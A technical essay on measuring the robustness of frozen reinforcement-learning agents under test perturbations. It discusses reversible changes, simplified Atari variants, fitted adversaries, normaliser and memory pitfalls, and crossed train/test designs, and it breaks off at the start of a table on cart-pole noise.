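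Task content covers the appearance and meaning of the scene, including colours, lighting, camera angle, distracting objects and the position of the goal. Changes to task content vary in their effect on the ceiling. A new colour may not affect it, but moving the goal beyond the reach of the robot's arm lowers it to the most an agent can earn without reaching the goal.

### Why rewards are an exception

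A frozen policy computes its actions from its observations. Only the learning algorithm uses the reward, and the experimenter has switched that off, so changing the reward at test cannot change the agent's actions. It can change the reported score if the experimenter adds up the altered rewards. The exception is an agent that receives its latest reward as an input, as some agents with a memory do. Changing the reward changes what that agent observes, and so can change its actions.

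Chen and colleagues deal with this by reversing their usual order, training agents with perturbed rewards and then testing the frozen agents in the normal environment. Some agents trained with rewards corrupted by random noise or a constant. Others received their accumulated reward only every 4, 16, 32 or 64 control steps, which makes it harder to tell which action earned it. These results, like those for reward noise in *Robust Gymnasium*, measure an effect on learning, so they should not be averaged with the performance drops of frozen agents tested in perturbed environments.

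### Reversible changes

An observation change is reversible if a fixed rule recovers the clean observation from the perturbed one. Every policy for the clean environment then has a counterpart that undoes the change and acts as before. The ceiling is therefore the same in both environments, and the entire drop in performance comes from a larger shortfall, as with the cue that was always reversed.

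In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) trained agents on Atari video games and then altered the frames they saw at test. In James Bond, one alteration multiplied the brightness of every pixel by 0.9 and added 20. The agent lost 91% of the difference between its clean score and a fixed minimum score. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the new values run from 20 to about 250. Nearly all of the loss was avoidable in principle, because the original values can be calculated from the new ones, apart from rounding.

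A recolouring meant to be reversible can still lose information. For River Raid, Korkmaz multiplied pixel values by 2.4 and subtracted 275. If the code then limits the results to the usual range, every pixel darker than about 115 turns black, and the differences between those pixels are lost. The agent's own processing can also make a recolouring irreversible for the policy, even if it is reversible on the screen. Many Atari agents convert each frame to grey before passing it to the network, so two colours of equal brightness become the same grey.

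Reversible changes are most informative when they are also small or familiar, like a slightly brighter screen. A fixed scrambling of all the pixels is also reversible, so it leaves the best achievable score unchanged, but it isn't a fair test because no person could play through it.

### Simplified tasks

Making the task easier is another way to avoid lowering the maximum achievable score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) built HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games. They could not edit the games' source code, so they overwrote values in the console's memory while the game ran. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to her joey, and one version removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw.

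The agents trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames, and then played about 30 variations of 17 games without further learning. Each score is an interquartile mean over 30 episodes, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. The learning algorithms included PPO and IMPALA. IMPALA trains with many copies of the game in parallel, and here it used a more complex network than most of the other algorithms.

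| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |
| Pong, opponent often stands still | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Boxing, agent's boxer coloured red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |
| StarGunner, flying enemies stand still | 29,288 | 4,244 | 166,881 | 878,106 |

To check that the changes were simplifications, Blüml and colleagues ran a study with about 130 people and 15 of the variations. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the changed version for 15. Human performance rose in 13 of the 15 games. It fell slightly in BankHeist, where the change adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change alters the maze. IMPALA's performance fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games, and the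 other algorithms generally did worse.

The human comparison is useful but imperfect. Everyone played the changed game last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. People also saw the games in colour. Agents that receive a list of objects and positions instead of pixels were largely insensitive to colour changes, so the fight with the red boxer had not itself become harder.

An easier game can also offer fewer points. Punching monkeys earns points in Kangaroo, so removing them may lower the maximum possible score even though it makes the kangaroo safer. Fruit and the joey were still worth points, but PPO earned none of them.

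Pong is the clearest case because no score can exceed 21. PPO scored 18 in the original game, so its shortfall from the best achievable score was at most 3. In the changed game it scored −15 while IMPALA scored 6, so its shortfall was at least 21. Allowing for some uncertainty in the scores, the shortfall therefore grew by at least 18 points, out of the 33 that PPO lost. Blüml and colleagues attribute such failures to shortcuts. In Pong, the opponent normally moves up and down with the ball, and agents learn to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

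### Checking that a solution remains

Many perturbations are neither reversible nor simplifications. For these, the experimenter can check solvability by finding one way to complete the perturbed task, using a person, a hand-written controller, a planning program or another trained agent. The return from that solution is a lower bound on the best achievable return, and the amount by which it exceeds the tested policy's return is a lower bound on how far that policy falls short of the best. IMPALA provided this comparison for PPO in Pong, and the adapted robot arm provided it for the frozen one by finishing under a heavy load when the frozen arm ran out of time.

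The check is valid only if the solver has the same sensors, motors and time limit as the policy. If the solver finds no solution, that is weak evidence that none exists, since the search may have been poor.

With random perturbations, the check should cover every test episode, not just the average setting. Suppose the experimenter moves a robot arm's target to a random place, and one place in ten is out of reach. The best possible success rate is then 90%, so a policy that scores 85% is close to the maximum. The experimenter can either report the 90% limit or remove the impossible episodes. The rule for removing them has to be fixed before the experimenter sees how any policy did, because otherwise they may be tempted to discard episodes that a favoured policy failed.

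### Random perturbations and fitted adversaries

Random perturbations are a common test. The experimenter draws the noise or friction from a stated distribution and tests every policy on that same distribution, or on the same draws if the seeds match. The result estimates average performance in those conditions, but it can easily miss a rare combination of values that would make the robot fall.

A fitted adversary searches for such combinations. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) made the idea prominent in deep reinforcement learning with *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They reasoned that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force on the robot. Too little friction, for instance, is like a missing force at the feet. They therefore trained a second agent to push the robot, for example at a two-legged walker's feet, and set that agent's reward to the negative of the robot's.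 Training alternated between the two agents, so the robot kept meeting pushes aimed at its current weaknesses.

Pinto and colleagues also tested frozen policies. They trained 50 policies per task from different random starts, froze each one, and trained a new adversary against it. Policies that had trained with an adversary did better than ordinarily trained ones. This is partly to be expected, since they had practised against similar opponents. They also generally did better in a further test, where every policy faced the same new values for the robots' mass and friction. The second result is stronger evidence of general robustness.

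When an adversary is fitted to each policy, each policy is tested against a different disturbance. Its score is its performance against the worst disturbance that one search found, and the true worst case is at least as bad. A policy may therefore look robust only because its adversary was poorly trained. Wang and Liu accept a rougher search to save computation. They estimate the effect of each misplaced onion or dish from recorded play, and they look for the changes that most shift the policy's choice of actions, which are not necessarily the ones that lose the most reward. A fair comparison gives every policy's adversary the same search budget, runs several searches per policy, and keeps the lowest score. The experimenter can also run every fitted adversary against every policy, so that all policies face the same disturbances.

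The adversary's strength also needs a limit. Pinto and colleagues note that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task. Even the best possible policy then scores poorly, so the test no longer separates good policies from bad ones.

A perturbation can do damage without being fitted to the policy. In James Bond, Korkmaz compared the fixed change in brightness with a method that computes, for each frame, a small alteration that makes the policy choose a different action. The fixed change removed 91% of the score (standard error 5 points), while the fitted method removed 45% (standard error 23 points).

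The two kinds of test can also rank policies differently. Korkmaz found that small increases in brightness ruined the performance of agents trained to resist fitted perturbations but barely affected ordinary agents. The paper concludes that ordinary training gives more robust policies, but its results are more mixed. Blurring the screen in BankHeist lowered an ordinary agent's score by 98% but barely changed the score of one of the specially trained agents. An agent's resistance to one kind of perturbation is weak evidence of its resistance to the other.

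### What RobustRLlib found as severity increased

The main grid compares 14 "robust" algorithms, designed to withstand perturbations, with 6 standard ones. Chen and colleagues rescale each score using two fixed reference points per task, where 0 is usually the score of a random policy and 100 is that of an expert or another good policy. From Q1 to Q4, both groups' scores fell, and the robust group's lead shrank from 10.3 points to 5.1.

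The lead may have shrunk because the best achievable score fell, which would narrow the gaps between all the methods. The scores can't confirm this because their reference points come from the clean task. A lead of 5.1 points at Q4 might even be a larger share of what was still achievable. Another possible reason is that the robust methods were trained for milder changes. DR-SAC, one of the strongest, trains with randomly varied physics. On the three walking and running robots, it varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10%, the range Q1 spans, whereas Q4 changes them by 40%.

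The lead also depends on the learning algorithm each method builds on. Three methods that train on imagined futures from a learned model of the environment beat the standard group by an average of 9.8 points. They beat IQL, the standard algorithm that all three extend, by an average of only 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 4.9. The methods that learn by interacting with the environment improved more clearly on their own base algorithms, by averages of 5.5 and 6.6 points in the two families.

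The type of perturbation a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it performed best. DR-SAC, designed for changed dynamics, performed best under those and also under delayed actions. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an adversary that falsifies its observations, performed best under both observation and action changes.

Chen and colleagues also combined several changes at once, and the two algorithms they tested fell below half of their normal scores. In both combined tests, changed dynamics lowered scores more than any other single source. That ranking depends on the size of each change. In one test, where an arm pushes an object to a goal, the masses of the arm's parts ranged from 0.03 to 32 times normal, while the goal moved by 25 centimetres. The sizes of these two changes can't be compared directly because they have no common unit.

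### Why harm need not rise with severity

Even for a single factor, the order of the levels depends on how distance from normal is measured. In the FetchReach row, motors at a tenth of normal strength are at Q3 and motors at double strength are at Q4. This order is right if distance is measured by subtraction (0.9 and 1.0), but backwards if it is measured by ratio (a factor of 10 and a factor of 2). In the CarRacing row, Q2 and Q3 are equally far from normal in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the altered actions in PointMaze have no distance scale.

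Even on a sensible scale, a larger perturbation can do less harm than a smaller one. The agent that copies an alternating light is always wrong at a delay of one step and right again at a delay of two, because the light has returned to the same side. A walking robot also moves rhythmically, so a long delay could in principle do less harm than a short one. Harm can also level off as the perturbation grows, because a robot that already falls at the first step can't do much worse.

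The same severity can also affect two policies very differently. Blüml and colleagues moved the protective shields in Space Invaders sideways by one pixel and by three. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored 4,173 in the original game, 1,314 with the one-pixel shift and 475 with the three-pixel shift. A later variant, i-DQN, scored 3,225, 3,853 and 1,037. Its apparent improvement at one pixel is well within the uncertainty, since the 95% intervals are 2,222 to 4,798 for the original game and 2,041 to 6,291 for the one-pixel shift. Its drop at three pixels is clear, and a test at one pixel alone would have missed it.

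Experimenters should therefore test several levels, plot increases and decreases separately, and avoid interpolating linearly between tested levels.

### The run at zero severity

One of the perturbation levels should be zero. At that level, the experimenter still runs the frozen policy through all the perturbation code, then compares the result with an ordinary clean test. If the simulator has no randomness, or both runs use the same random draws, the two runs should match step by step. Otherwise, their average returns should differ only by chance.

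A mismatch means the code is changing something besides the intended factor. A delay buffer may hold each action for one step even when the delay is zero. An image filter may return pixel values between 0 and 1 to a network that takes values from 0 to 255. The code may add noise before the program limits commands to their legal range instead of after, or it may skip a rescaling step that the policy relies on. Each of these errors can cause a large drop in performance that looks like brittleness. Chen and colleagues run the normal setting of every factor alongside their 220 perturbed settings, which provides the same check if those runs pass through the perturbation code.

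The run at zero can't reveal a perturbation that has too little effect. If the simulator reads gravity only once, at startup, a later change has no effect, and every policy looks perfectly robust. So the experimenter should also measure the perturbed quantity directly at one non-zero level, for example by dropping an object and timing its fall.

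## Freezing the agent and keeping the perturbation out of its training

The frozen-policy drop compares one agent in two environments, so the agent has to be the same in both. Switching off the learning algorithm fixes the weights, but other parts of the agent can still change between or during tests. The comparison also assumes clean training, meaning that the perturbation played no part in producing the agent or in the researcher's choice of it.

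### What to fix besides the weights

Many agents rescale each observation before it reaches the network. A normaliser keeps a running mean and standard deviation for each sensor, subtracts the mean from every new reading and divides by the standard deviation. In Stable-Baselines3, a widely used reinforcement-learning library, the VecNormalize wrapper does this. By default it updates its statistics at every step, in tests as well as in training.

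Suppose a joint sensor's readings had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and at test the experimenter adds 2 to every reading. With a frozen normaliser, the network receives 2 when the true angle is 0. An updating normaliser includes the shifted readings in its running statistics. If it has already counted n readings and the test adds m more, its mean moves to 2m/(n + m). Its standard deviation also grows for a while, because it now pools two groups of readings with different means. The table shows the results after 20 test episodes of 1,000 steps, assuming the robot still moves as it did in training.

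| Normaliser during the test | Mean afterwards | Standard deviation afterwards | Network's input when the true angle is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Updating, 2,000,000 earlier readings | 0.02 | 1.02 | 1.94 |
| Updating, 20,000 earlier readings | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Updating, 2,000 earlier readings | 1.82 | 1.15 | 0.16 |
| Updating, no earlier readings | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

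In the last row, the updating normaliser has removed the offset and so hidden any drop it would have caused. Because a constant offset is reversible, that drop would have been entirely avoidable, which is the kind the test is meant to find.

After long training, the normaliser's mean hardly changes in a test of this length. The serious error is to load the agent's weights without its statistics, so that the test starts with a new normaliser. The documentation for Gymnasium, a library of standard environments, warns that a new normaliser will not rescale observations correctly. Gymnasium's update rule always puts the first normalised reading within 0.01 of zero, whatever the raw value, so the clean score may suffer too.

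Some normalisers give old readings less and less weight, so their statistics can change quickly even after long training. *NASDAQ* (2026) proposes one for agents that are still learning, based on a moving average of each episode's statistics. If each new episode had a weight of 10%, twenty perturbed episodes would remove 88% of the offset.

If the normaliser's statistics keep changing during testing, the results also depend on the order of the tests. After the perturbed test in the table's third row, the normaliser's mean is 1.00. If a clean test came next, the network would at first receive −0.71 when the true angle was 0, and the clean score might fall because of a perturbation that had already ended.

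Stable-Baselines3's *Examples* gives the correct procedure for VecNormalize:

1. Save the statistics to their own file when saving the agent.
2. Load them onto the test environment.
3. Set `training` to False, so that they stop changing.
4. Set `norm_reward` to False, so that the rewards keep their original scale.

The third step is easy to miss. The file stores the `training` setting along with the statistics, so loading the file usually turns updating back on.

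PyTorch's *RunningMeanStd* saves its running statistics in the same record as a network's weights, which makes them harder to lose. Gymnasium's older normaliser always updates its statistics, while the current one updates them by default but has a setting to stop this. In the Simba architecture, which *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, the normaliser is the first stage of the network. Its statistics change as observations arrive, not through the learning algorithm's weight updates, so the experimenter has to check separately that they have stopped changing.

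Batch normalisation causes a similar problem deeper in the network. It rescales the network's internal signals using the current batch's statistics during training and stored averages during testing. *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics* (2025) points out that the stored averages may not suit shifted data. Some methods deliberately update them from the test data, which the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) counts as a form of adaptation. An experimenter who leaves the network in training mode gets the same adaptation by accident. If several robots run in parallel in this mode, each robot's actions also depend on what the others observe.

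The way the agent selects actions also needs to be held constant. Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* recommends a separate test environment because most algorithms add random variation to the actions during training, called exploration noise. Some policies produce a probability for each action, and the experimenter can either sample from those probabilities or always take the most likely action. The library's built-in test function takes the most likely action by default, according to Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper*, but a researcher's own test code may sample.

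Choosing most-likely actions in one test and sampling actions in the other distorts the measured drop in return. Suppose the agent that follows a left-or-right cue gives the cued side a probability of 0.9, and in the perturbed test the experimenter flips the cue with probability 0.2. With most-likely actions, the agent's return falls from 1 to 0.8, a drop of 0.2. With sampled actions, it falls from 0.9 to 0.74, a drop of 0.16. If the experimenter used most-likely actions in the clean test and sampled actions in the perturbed test, the drop would be 0.26, larger than with either method alone.

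The experimenter can catch most of these errors by running the clean test before and after all the perturbed ones, with the same random draws. The test results and the agent's saved weights and statistics should be the same both times.

### Frozen weights and changing behaviour

Some agents adapt during a test even though their weights don't change. A recurrent policy carries a memory from step to step. A language model can change its approach after reading an error message in the conversation, which researchers call in-context learning. Other agents write notes to a file and read them in later tasks. In each case, the weights fix how the agent responds to a given history, but the history keeps growing.

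Suppose the cue is always reversed at test, with one choice per episode, and the agent sees after each choice whether it was right. It follows the cue until the cue is wrong once, then does the opposite. If the experimenter clears its memory after every episode, it is wrong every time and earns 0. If its memory is kept, it is wrong only once, so its average return is 0.95 over 20 episodes and 0.995 over 200. The weights are identical in all three cases, so a score for such an agent means little without the reset rule and the number of episodes.

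*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) defines test-time adaptation as a rule that updates a policy's parameters, the observations it receives, or both, without using rewards or labels. This definition covers a normaliser that keeps updating but not a recurrent memory, although both can cancel a constant offset. "Frozen weights" is therefore a clearer description of an agent with a memory than "frozen behaviour".

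Memory is part of the agent rather than a flaw in the test, and the experimenter should handle it as the agent's users would. A walking robot that starts each run afresh should have its memory cleared between episodes, particularly if training also cleared it. An office assistant that keeps its notes from one task to the next should keep them in the test. In both cases, the clean and perturbed tests should start from the same saved memory, so that notes written in one test don't affect the other.

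When memory persists across episodes, an average over all of them hides the agent's adaptation. For agents that keep learning after a shift, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* measures performance immediately after the shift, before the agent has learned from the new conditions, and reports recovery time separately. For an agent that keeps notes, the experimenter can similarly report the first episode separately and plot the later scores in order, repeating the whole sequence several times from the same starting memory.

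ATLA-SA-PPO, one of the strongest agents in RobustRLlib, has a memory of this kind. It uses a history of 100 steps (0.8 seconds of movement on Hopper), which Chen and colleagues say lets it infer a lasting perturbation. Plain PPO has no such memory and trained for 2 million steps, compared with about 5 million for ATLA-SA-PPO, so ATLA-SA-PPO's advantage can't all be credited to training against an adversary.

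### How the perturbation gets into clean training

A researcher can train an agent in a clean environment and still let the perturbation influence which agent is tested. One of Stable-Baselines3's examples shows how this could happen. The code trains an agent to control a pendulum for 5,000 steps. Every 500 steps, it runs five test episodes in a second environment with different gravity, and it keeps the version of the agent with the best score so far. The example is only meant to demonstrate the software, but if a researcher copied it and then reported the saved agent's score under that same gravity, they would be testing an agent selected for how well it handled the perturbation.

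This inflates the result in two ways. First, the highest score is partly luck. Even if ten versions were equally good, the highest of their ten average scores would be about 1.5 standard errors too high, an error that a new set of test episodes would remove. Second, the versions may really differ in robustness, which retesting cannot correct. For example, if scores are roughly normally distributed, picking the best of D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers by its score on pixelated images would gain about 5 points over the average with no change to the training.

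The same applies to hyperparameters, settings such as the size of the network or the strength of the entropy bonus. Researchers can avoid the problem by using only clean scores to choose, or by tuning on one set of perturbations and testing on another. In their standard tasks, Chen and colleagues test the final version of every algorithm except RFQI, which keeps its own rule for choosing the best version. That may give RFQI an advantage even if the rule uses only clean scores.

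Data augmentation trains an agent on altered copies of its data, and those alterations can also resemble the test perturbation. An agent trained on randomly brightened images is already prepared for a brightness test, even if the researcher calls its training environment clean. Training against false sensor readings has the same effect. On Hopper, ATLA-SA-PPO trains against errors of up to 0.075 in its rescaled observations, while the fitted observation attacks in the benchmark are limited to 0.02 and 0.05. If those limits use the same scale, the agent has trained against larger errors than it meets in the test, although a different method generates the training errors.

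Randomised physics creates the most visible overlap, because researchers usually publish the ranges. Chen and colleagues state openly that their tasks in Isaac Lab, a robot simulator, "do not hold the shift grid out from training". Two of the five methods, PPO and RAMU-PPO, trained in the normal environment. The other three, DR-PPO, ATLA-PPO and SPiDR-PPO, trained with randomised conditions. For the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, the published ranges are:

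| Factor | Range in training | Test value outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Contact friction | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Mass of body parts | ×0.7 to ×1.3 | ×1.5 |
| Centre of mass | up to 0.1 m off | 0.15 m off |
| Torque noise | 10% of the limit | 20% |
| Action delay | 20 to 60 ms | 80 ms |
| Motor gains | ×0.75 to ×1.25 | none |
| Pushes | 1 m/s | none |

The G1 test has 31 conditions. Two are the normal setting on flat and rough ground, six lie inside the training range, 18 lie on its edge, and only five lie beyond it. Chen and colleagues sensibly base the performance score on those five, but their safety score is the share of episodes in which the robot survives delays of 20 to 80 ms. The randomised agents may have met most of those delays in training, so a high survival rate could reflect that practice rather than an ability to cope with new delays.

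It is also unclear exactly which conditions DR-PPO was trained on. A separate list of its settings for the G1 includes only noisy observations and pushes of up to 0.5 m/s in each direction every 10 to 15 seconds, not varied friction, mass or delay. If that list is complete, many of the conditions "inside the range" were absent from DR-PPO's training.

In the other Isaac Lab task, a robot arm opens a drawer, and all 14 perturbed conditions lie outside the published training ranges. For example, training varied the cabinet's mass from 0.8 to 1.2 times normal, and the test uses 0.6 and 1.4. DR-PPO opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes. This is good evidence that it handles values somewhat outside its training ranges, but not that it handles an unfamiliar kind of change. The comparison with PPO is also uneven. Each test condition moves one factor outside its range while the others keep their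 training randomisation. PPO trained without that randomisation, so it faces several changes at once, while DR-PPO faces only one.

A test inside the training range is still useful because it measures whether training under varied conditions worked. Its result is closer to J(p,p), the return of an agent that trained under the perturbation, than to J(c,p), so it should have its own column in the results. If a model's training data is undisclosed, readers can't tell with confidence whether a test falls inside the training range.

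### Defences added at test time

A researcher can also leave the policy unchanged and add code around it, such as a filter that removes noise from the observations. *The Implementation of Test Time Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. The code makes several perturbed versions of the observed state, the unchanged network chooses an action for each, and the agent takes the most common choice. In stable conditions, average performance rose by 4.78% and the success rate by 9%. The agent also withstood moderate noise better, but its performance declined in highly chaotic conditions.

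The perturbation here acts on the policy plus the defence, which together form a different policy with the same weights. The defended policy's drop therefore has to be measured from its own clean score. Suppose the bare policy scores 200 in the clean test and 150 in the perturbed one, while the defended policy scores 210 and 170. The drops are 50 and 40. Subtracting the defended policy's perturbed score from the bare policy's clean score would give a drop of 30 and exaggerate the defence's benefit.

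A defence can also show that some of the bare policy's loss was avoidable, provided it uses only information the agent had. In the earlier example with three cue readings, a filter that replaced the first reading with the majority of the three would raise the one-reading policy's return from 0.8 to the ceiling of 0.896 without changing the weights.

If the test includes a fitted adversary, the experimenter has to fit it to the combination. RobustRLlib's observation attack computes the small change to the input that would most alter the network's output, and it needs a differentiable network, one whose output changes smoothly with its input. A majority vote changes in jumps, so such an attack may fail to find the damaging input, which would make the defence look stronger than it is.

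### A checklist for published studies

The answers to these questions are often in a paper's appendix or its code.

1. **Statistics.** Did the researchers load the normaliser's training statistics and stop updating them? Was batch normalisation in test mode?
2. **Actions.** Did both tests use the same rule, sampled or most likely, with exploration noise switched off?
3. **Memory.** When did the experimenter clear it, and did the clean and perturbed tests start from the same state?
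4. **Selection.** Which scores decided the final version of the agent and its hyperparameters? If perturbed scores did, was the final test on different perturbations?
5. **Augmentation.** Does any alteration of the training data resemble a test perturbation, including noise from an adversary?
6. **Ranges.** For each factor, is the test value inside the training range, on its edge or beyond it, and do the results separate these cases?
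7. **Comparisons.** Which of the agents trained in the clean environment, and which had practised with something similar to the test?
8. **Defences.** Did any extra code run between the environment and the policy? If so, are there clean and perturbed scores both with and without it, and did any adversary attack the whole combination?

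## Adding comparison agents trained under the perturbation

Even a correctly measured drop in score doesn't show how much of the loss a better policy could have avoided, because only clean-trained agents were tested. An experimenter can learn more by training other agents under the perturbation and testing them in both the clean and perturbed environments. If J(a,b) is the score of agents trained in condition a and tested in condition b, with c for clean and p for perturbed, this adds J(p,p) and J(p,c) to J(c,c) and J(c,p).

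### What the added scores measure

J(p,p) is the return of the matched agent, which trains and is tested under the same perturbation, like a walking robot that learns on a slippery floor and stays on it. Its lead over the clean-trained agent in the perturbed test is the mismatch gap:

J(p,p) − J(c,p).

The best achievable return in that test is the same for both agents, so a drop in it can't explain a gap between them. If the matched agent scores higher by more than chance would explain, the clean-trained agent fell short of the best achievable return by at least the difference. If the matched agent scores the same or lower, the clean-trained agent's policy may be the best possible, or the matched agent may have learned badly.

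J(p,c) is the perturbed-trained agent's return in the clean test. Comparing it with J(c,c) isolates the effect of the perturbation on learning, since only the training differs. A robot that learned on a slippery floor may take short, careful steps and walk a little slowly on a normal one. If it can barely walk on either floor, its training probably failed, and its score on the slippery floor is weak evidence of what was possible there.

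A mixture-trained agent trains in the clean environment in some episodes and the perturbed one in others, which tests whether one policy can handle both. If the observations show which environment the agent is in, as a darker camera image does, a single policy can in principle perform as well in each environment as the best policy for it. Otherwise, the policy may have to compromise between the two. The clean episodes can also make learning easier, so a mixture-trained agent sometimes outperforms the matched agent even in the perturbed test. Experimenters can also vary the proportion of perturbed episodes, as researchers have done with one feature of the game CoinRun to find out what an agent relied on.

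The four scores J(c,c), J(c,p), J(p,c) and J(p,p) form a two-by-two factorial design, the usual layout in statistics for studying two factors together. Its interaction is

J(c,c) + J(p,p) − J(c,p) − J(p,c).

The interaction equals the clean-trained agents' drop minus the perturbed-trained agents' drop. Equivalently, it is the mismatch gap plus J(c,c) − J(p,c), which is how much perturbed training lowers the score in the clean test. If the interaction is zero, the perturbation lowers both groups' scores by the same number of points, and if it is positive, the clean-trained agents lose more.

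### An invented example

The scores in this table are invented. Assume that no policy can score more than 100 in the clean test.

| Training | Clean test | Perturbed test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 | 50 |
| Perturbed | 80 | 70 |
| Mixture | not needed here | 75 |

The frozen-policy drop is 40 and the mismatch gap is 20. The perturbed-trained agent loses 10 points between the tests, so the interaction is 40 − 10 = 30.

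The drop equals the fall in the ceiling plus the growth in the shortfall, and we can bound both using the scores in the table. The mixture-trained agent scored 75, so the perturbed ceiling is at least 75. The clean ceiling is at most 100, so the ceiling fell by at most 25. Since the drop was 40, the shortfall grew by at least 15 points. If the perturbation only makes the observations less informative, the ceiling can't have risen, so the shortfall grew by at most 40.

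In general, the growth in the shortfall is at least

[best perturbed score found − J(c,p)] − [upper limit on the clean ceiling − J(c,c)].

Here that is 25 − 10 = 15. The clean-trained agent could already have fallen short by at most 10 in the clean test, so a comparison agent has to beat it by more than 10 in the perturbed test to show that the shortfall grew.

If the matched agent had scored 45 and nobody had trained the mixture agent, the best perturbed score found would be the clean-trained agent's 50. The ceiling might then have fallen by as much as 50, and the lower limit on the growth in the shortfall would be 0 − 10 = −10. The shortfall might have grown by as much as 40 points or shrunk by as much as 10, so the limits would be of no practical use. The experimenter could have calculated them from the clean-trained agent's two scores, without any retraining. The clean-trained agent is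 unchanged, and its loss may be just as avoidable as before.

The interaction can't replace these limits. If the perturbed-trained agent scored 60 in the clean test and 50 in the perturbed one, the interaction would still be 30, but the mismatch gap would be zero. The entire interaction would come from perturbed training lowering the clean score.

### Early crossed experiments

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, trained DQN agents on the video games Breakout and Pong until their scores had nearly levelled off. They then altered each frame with probability 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 or 1 while training continued. Each alteration was a tiny change to the pixels, computed from the agent's own network to make the agent choose a wrong action.

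At probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, the agents' scores fell and then recovered, but at 0.8 and 1 they did not recover during the experiment. Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery depends on DQN's learning from random batches of stored experience, because altered frames have to accumulate before they make up enough of each batch for the agent to adjust.

They then tested the trained policies. On clean frames, the 0.2 and 0.4 agents did almost as well as the original agent, while the other two did far worse. When every frame was altered, the agents trained under attack did better than the agent trained without it. The 0.2 and 0.4 agents had in effect trained on a mixture of clean and altered frames, and only the agent trained with attack probability 1 had training conditions that matched the perturbed test. The attack used each agent's own network, so the agents did not all face the same altered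 frames.

If Behzadan and Munir had stopped training and frozen the agents at the low point, the 0.2 and 0.4 conditions would have looked harmful.

A year later, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, crossed training and test conditions on six control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and running with a simulated robot. Each task had three versions:

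- **Deterministic:** the physical parameters, such as those of the robot's body, keep their default values.
- **Random:** each episode draws every parameter from a range around its default.
- **Extreme:** each episode draws every parameter from outside that range, on either side.

An agent trained and tested on the Random version is a matched agent. When the same agent is tested on the Extreme version, every parameter lies outside its training range.

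Packer and colleagues compared two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two methods meant to improve generalisation. EPOpt learns only from the lowest-scoring share of its training episodes. RL² gives the policy a memory that lasts across several episodes in the same environment, so it can infer the physics. The standard algorithms generally did better than both. After training on varied physics, they did fairly well on similar variation but worse on the Extreme version. EPOpt helped only when combined with PPO, on tasks with continuous actions and with one of the two network designs. RL² was difficult to train and scored lower than the other methods with the same training resources. A policy that can identify its environment should in principle have an advantage, so the low scores of RL² reflect the difficulty of training it more than the limits of the tasks.

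Zhao and colleagues trained their simulated walker under four kinds of perturbation, including the sensor noise described earlier. Each row below compares clean training with training at a perturbation scale of 0.2, and the perturbed test uses the same scale.

| Perturbation | Drop | Mismatch gap | Clean-test cost of perturbed training | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 1201.7 | 513.9 | 41.0 | 554.9 |
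| Motor noise | 1582.5 | 947.7 | 82.3 | 1030.0 |
| Physics redrawn at every step | 622.8 | 91.9 | −5.5 | 86.4 |
| Physics redrawn once per episode | 496.4 | −243.5 | 307.2 | 63.7 |

Zhao and colleagues found that perturbed training clearly helped with sensor and motor noise, but not with either kind of varied physics. Under motor noise, the clean-trained walkers scored at least 947.7 points below the best achievable return. We can't tell how much the noise increased their shortfall, because nobody knows the highest possible return for this walker without noise, and the clean-trained policies may already have been well below it.

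In the last row, the walkers trained under the perturbation did worse in both tests, but the interaction is still positive. The differences in that row may be due to chance, but a positive interaction clearly doesn't require perturbed training to improve performance in either test.

Agents trained at one perturbation strength can also show that some of the loss at another strength is avoidable. When tested with motor noise at a scale of 0.4, walkers trained with motor noise at 0.2 scored 1951.5, while walkers trained without noise scored 919.7. For sensor noise, the corresponding scores were 1303.8 and 937.8.

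The matched score, like the clean score, has to come from testing the agents after they are frozen. The walkers trained with sensor noise averaged only 1424.0 during training, and using that figure would change the mismatch gap from 513.9 to −1098.2.

### A case where the limits are narrow

In some tasks, the highest possible score without perturbation is easy to find. Li (2020), in *Search for Robust Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to balance a pole on a cart for 200 steps, earning one point per step, so no policy can score more than 200. Li used the same four levels of sensor noise in training and testing. A noise level of 1 adds errors as large as the usual spread of each reading when the cart moves at random.

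The clean-trained agents reached the best possible clean score with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best policies found so far. Their shortfall in the clean test was therefore about zero, so if other agents outscore them in a noisy test, the whole gap is growth in the shortfall. Scores in the table are scaled so that the clean-trained agents' score in the clean test is 1.

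| Test noise | Clean-trained score | Best noise-trained score | Drop | Fall in the ceiling, at most | Growth in the shortfall, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
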